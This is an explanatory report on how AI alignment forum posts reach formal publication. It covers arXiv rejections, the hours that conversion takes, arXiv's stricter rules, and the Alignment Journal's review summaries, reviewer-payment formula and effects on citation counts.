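Neel Nanda printed his post about grokking to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv. Grokking is when a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. arXiv's moderators rejected the submission as a "blog post", which arXiv does not accept. Other commenters blamed the formatting, because one of the moderators had apparently liked the analysis. Nanda hired someone to convert the post to LaTeX for about $200, but arXiv rejected that version too. The research reached arXiv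 in January 2023 as *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote with four co-authors.

Steven Byrnes had a similar experience with a series of posts on brain-like AI. He hired someone to convert the series to a PDF, and arXiv rejected it without giving a reason. He could only guess whether the moderators objected to the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects. He put the document on OSF, another research repository, and was satisfied with that.

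These two cases show that submission can fail even after an author has paid for formatting, but not how often, since authors whose submissions went smoothly had less reason to comment.

### How long conversion takes

David Manheim, who had helped move three pieces of forum work to arXiv, gave rough estimates of the time involved.

| Work | Original version | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on Goodhart's law (measures becoming unreliable when people optimise for them) | Well under 300 hours of direct work, plus about 50 hours of discussion | About 100 hours |
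| Report on a project to model AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 hours, including the research | A few dozen hours and about $2,000 of editing |
| Paper on why people study agent foundations | Under 20 hours to write the post | 89 hours by one author and 20 to 60 by the other |

By these figures, converting the third work took between 109 and 149 hours, and writing the original post took about 20 more, so the conversion took roughly five to seven times as long as the post. Manheim put the total at close to 150 hours, which surprised him.

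Much of that time went into further writing, figures and citations, which Manheim considered substantive and valuable. He saw no such value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with LaTeX margins and diagrams. A better formatting tool would therefore have saved only some of the 150 hours. The LessWrong team had nearly finished a feature to export posts as academic-looking PDFs when it ran into a problem and shelved the feature.

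Converting all of the roughly 2,000 posts from the Alignment Forum's first three years would be impractical. At 100 hours each, they would take about 100 years of full-time work. Converting the best 5% would take about five years, which a few funded editors could manage. One commenter suggested that other people could choose, format and submit the posts, so that the authors would have nothing to do. The commenter's main concern was how to link the submission to the right person's arXiv account.

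### What arXiv accepts

Another commenter suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a post that took less than 300 hours of work should probably not go on arXiv. arXiv's moderators reject work below a certain standard, even from professors, and the commenter did not want the alignment community to annoy them. The Goodhart paper suggests that 300 hours is too strict, at least if only time spent on the post counts. But Manheim had spent much longer thinking about the subject beforehand, and he regretted putting a different, poorly researched piece on arXiv.

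The same commenter advised authors to put conceptual work in arXiv's Computers and Society section, and not to list technical deep learning work only under artificial intelligence. Kirchner and colleagues used their classifier to search only arXiv's AI section, so they could miss a converted post listed solely under Computers and Society.

arXiv has since become stricter. In October 2025, its computer science section announced that it would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Workshop review generally does not count. In January 2026, arXiv also stopped letting first-time authors qualify with an institutional email address alone. Authors who have no earlier arXiv paper in the field now need a personal endorsement from an established author.

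arXiv now requires arguments for a research agenda and surveys of a problem to pass review at a journal or conference first. Much of what appears on the forums is work of this kind, so authors can no longer use arXiv to make it citable before review. An academic address alone also no longer qualifies a new author to submit, which mainly affects newcomers. Students who have such an address must now find an endorser, as independent researchers already had to.

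### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal aims to combine the speed of online publication with the standing of a good academic venue. Its organisers criticised conferences for relying on a limited pool of rushed and poorly motivated reviewers, and traditional journals for being slow, expensive and conservative. They also argued that experts who review work on the forums receive little academic credit. They chose a journal over a conference because a journal can publish throughout the year, recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields and operate without an annual event.

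The organisers plan to give each article a DOI and to use author identifiers similar to ORCID. These would give databases information that forum posts usually lack. The journal will have an eISSN, the standard number for an online periodical. Authors will pay no fees, and anyone will be able to read and reuse the articles under an open licence.

The Alignment Journal will be archival, so its version of a paper will be the permanent version of record and authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference. The organisers hope that fast review will establish this version early, before citations are split between several versions. Authors could presumably still submit work that began as a forum post, because a post is not a journal or conference publication. The journal also welcomes good synthesis and does not insist on strict novelty, which helps authors who want to turn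 an old series of posts into a paper.

Publishers often find reviewers by searching databases of published work, so they may miss researchers who write only on forums. The Alignment Journal is developing a tool that uses language models to suggest reviewers whom citation networks might not connect to a paper. It also lists papers under review on its website, so that researchers can volunteer to review them.

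### Published review summaries

With each accepted paper, the Alignment Journal will publish a short guide written by one of the paper's reviewers, first called a "reviewer abstract" and now a "review summary". The organisers argue that confidential reviews waste most of the reviewers' work, because readers learn only that the paper was accepted. Fully public reviews avoid this, but the organisers think they make people less honest and more combative, and lead to discussion that is tedious to read.

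The reviewer describes the paper's content, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and may draw on the whole review discussion. The suggested length is 150 to 500 words. The instructions ask reviewers not to give an overall verdict, and to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of calling something weak. Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors cannot agree on the wording.

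The organisers tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and saw very little conflict between authors and reviewers. The summaries gave readers information that karma and citation counts don't provide. One described a result about random neural networks as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. Daniel Herrmann summarised Abram Demski's paper on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Herrmann warned that readers looking for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic, and said the paper's contribution was conceptual. He also identified an assumption that favoured updateless theories.

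Demski's paper also shows how formal publication can leave forum work uncredited. Its abstract traces the theory to Wei Dai's 2009 proposal and draws on Andrew Critch's 2022 idea of agent boundaries, both published on LessWrong. OpenAlex drops references to works it has no record of, so formal publication would not by itself give Dai or Critch a recorded citation. If later researchers cite only the paper, the posts behind it may become less visible.

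### Paying reviewers

The Alignment Journal expects to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 for a paper. Its organisers gave an illustrative formula, which can be written as

payment = *q*(100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + 300*a*

Here *p* is the number of pages excluding appendices; *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise; *w* is the number of weeks the review arrives before a four-week deadline; and *a* is 1 if the reviewer also writes the published summary and 0 if not.

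For a 20-page paper, the base payment is 100 + 20 × 20 = $500. A standard review submitted within three weeks is one week early and earns 500 + 100 = $600. An excellent review submitted within two weeks, by the reviewer who also writes the summary, earns 2 × 500 + 200 + 300 = $1,500. If the second reviewer is equally good and fast but doesn't write the summary, the two reviews cost $2,700 in total. The organisers consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

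The formula rewards thoroughness more than speed for long papers. For a 20-page paper, an excellent rating adds $500, while an immediate review could earn a speed bonus of at most $400. For a five-page paper, the rating adds $200, which a reviewer could match by finishing two weeks early.

ODYSSEY used simpler rates. It offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if the review was excellent, and $100 for the summary. The average cost was about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply after the conference, which might be because the payments did not depend on the later discussion or because the conference deadline had passed. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, so the trial shows little about whether money improves reviews.

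The organisers listed several risks. Reviewers may dispute the editor's rating or suspect that favourable reviews earn more, and editors may reward their friends. Some academics may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Many government employees and foreign students cannot accept payment, so the journal plans to offer a donation to charity instead, which is a weaker incentive. The organisers say they will change or abandon the payments if they do harm.

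### What the journal will not solve

The Alignment Journal requires each submission to be available as a preprint on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. An author may therefore have to satisfy arXiv's moderators before the journal's editors look at the work. The journal reviews papers in any format, but this saves an author little time if arXiv has already required conventional formatting. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository does not permit. This should help with reviews and position papers, which arXiv now wants accepted elsewhere first. OSF is not on the list, so Byrnes would have needed an exception or another repository.

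The scope is also narrow. The editors want work whose claims would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, an analysed protocol or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They accept experiments that test these claims, and also invite rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems. They welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, which could suit exploratory forum work.

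The editors will decline several common kinds of work without review:

- benchmark and dataset papers
- reports of what researchers found inside a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- evaluations of a model's abilities or tendencies with no theoretical or conceptual advance
- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory
- agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
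- surveys without deep synthesis.

They are also unlikely, for now, to review work on governance or on how people interact with AI. Many influential strategy posts will therefore remain outside the journal, as will most short research updates.

These limits make sense for a journal meant to fill a gap. Conferences already publish plenty of interpretability and red-teaming research, but the count of three leading conferences includes only 27 papers on agent foundations in almost eight years. If the journal published ten such papers a year, that would be about three times the conferences' combined yearly average.

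### Progress by October 2026

The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy, who developed much of her work on the Alignment Forum. One of its two managing editors is Jess Riedel, who previously compiled the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database with Angelica Deibel. A pooled donor fund and smaller contributions from other supporters paid for the journal's first year. The organisers have promised to keep accepted papers online whatever happens to the journal.

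The first submissions to *The Alignment Journal* were expected in April 2026 at the earliest. The journal later began inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open to everyone in October. It announced on 22 October 2026 that submissions were open.

On the same day, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. Together they had three of the nine reviewers they needed. Two papers had no reviewer yet, which suggests that finding reviewers could slow the journal even when it pays them. Three papers prove or derive general results about AI agents. The fourth, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, surveys the limitations of more than 20 proposed ways to control a superintelligent system, so the editors do not reject every survey at the first stage.

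### Costs and benefits of formal publication

Delay matters less because the required preprint is public before review begins, so readers can use the work during review. The organisers hope eventually to publish within about a month of submission, though not at the start. That would be much faster than a traditional journal but much slower than a forum.

Authors may lose more from the change in how their work is discussed. The journal keeps its review discussion confidential, so readers will see the summary but not the exchange behind it. Reviewers may publish their own comments, but not the authors' replies. On a forum, anyone can follow the discussion and join in. Discussion of the Goodhart post took about half as long as converting it into a paper, and part of the conversion was spent covering points on which Manheim disagreed with the original. Authors can keep the benefit of open discussion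 by posting first and submitting later, if they have time for both.

The time needed to convert most posts is hard to justify. A short note that a few specialists read and answer has already served its purpose, and 100 hours of rewriting would take time away from new research. Conversion makes more sense for a finished result that outsiders could use, particularly if the author needs publications for a job or visa. It also makes sense when rewriting would fix real weaknesses in the research. Language models have made formatting easier, but the journal's organisers still find that accurate conversion takes human effort.

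### Effects on bibliometric counts

Each remedy would add forum work to some counts and leave it out of others.

| Remedy | Where the work could appear | Where it would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong exports posts as PDFs | Google Scholar, and perhaps Semantic Scholar | Collections limited to arXiv, journals or conferences |
| An author rewrites a post for arXiv | arXiv collections and most large databases | Conference counts and peer-reviewed collections |
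| An author uses OSF instead | Databases that collect OSF's records | Collections limited to arXiv |
| The Alignment Journal publishes the work | Peer-reviewed collections and databases that use DOIs | Counts of conference papers |

In every row, citations to the original post may remain separate from citations to the new version.

Converting forum posts into papers can also create a false trend. Suppose researchers write 100 new papers in each of two years, and in the second year they also convert 30 posts from earlier years. The count of papers would rise by 30% even though researchers had produced no more new work than the year before. Dating each work by its first public version would remove the increase and place the 30 works in the years they first appeared.

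The converted posts would be a poor sample of forum research, because authors with money, time or a need for credentials are more likely to convert their work, and the journal's editors will select for theory. If the number of theoretical papers rises after 2026, an analyst should check how many began as posts before concluding that more researchers have taken up theory.
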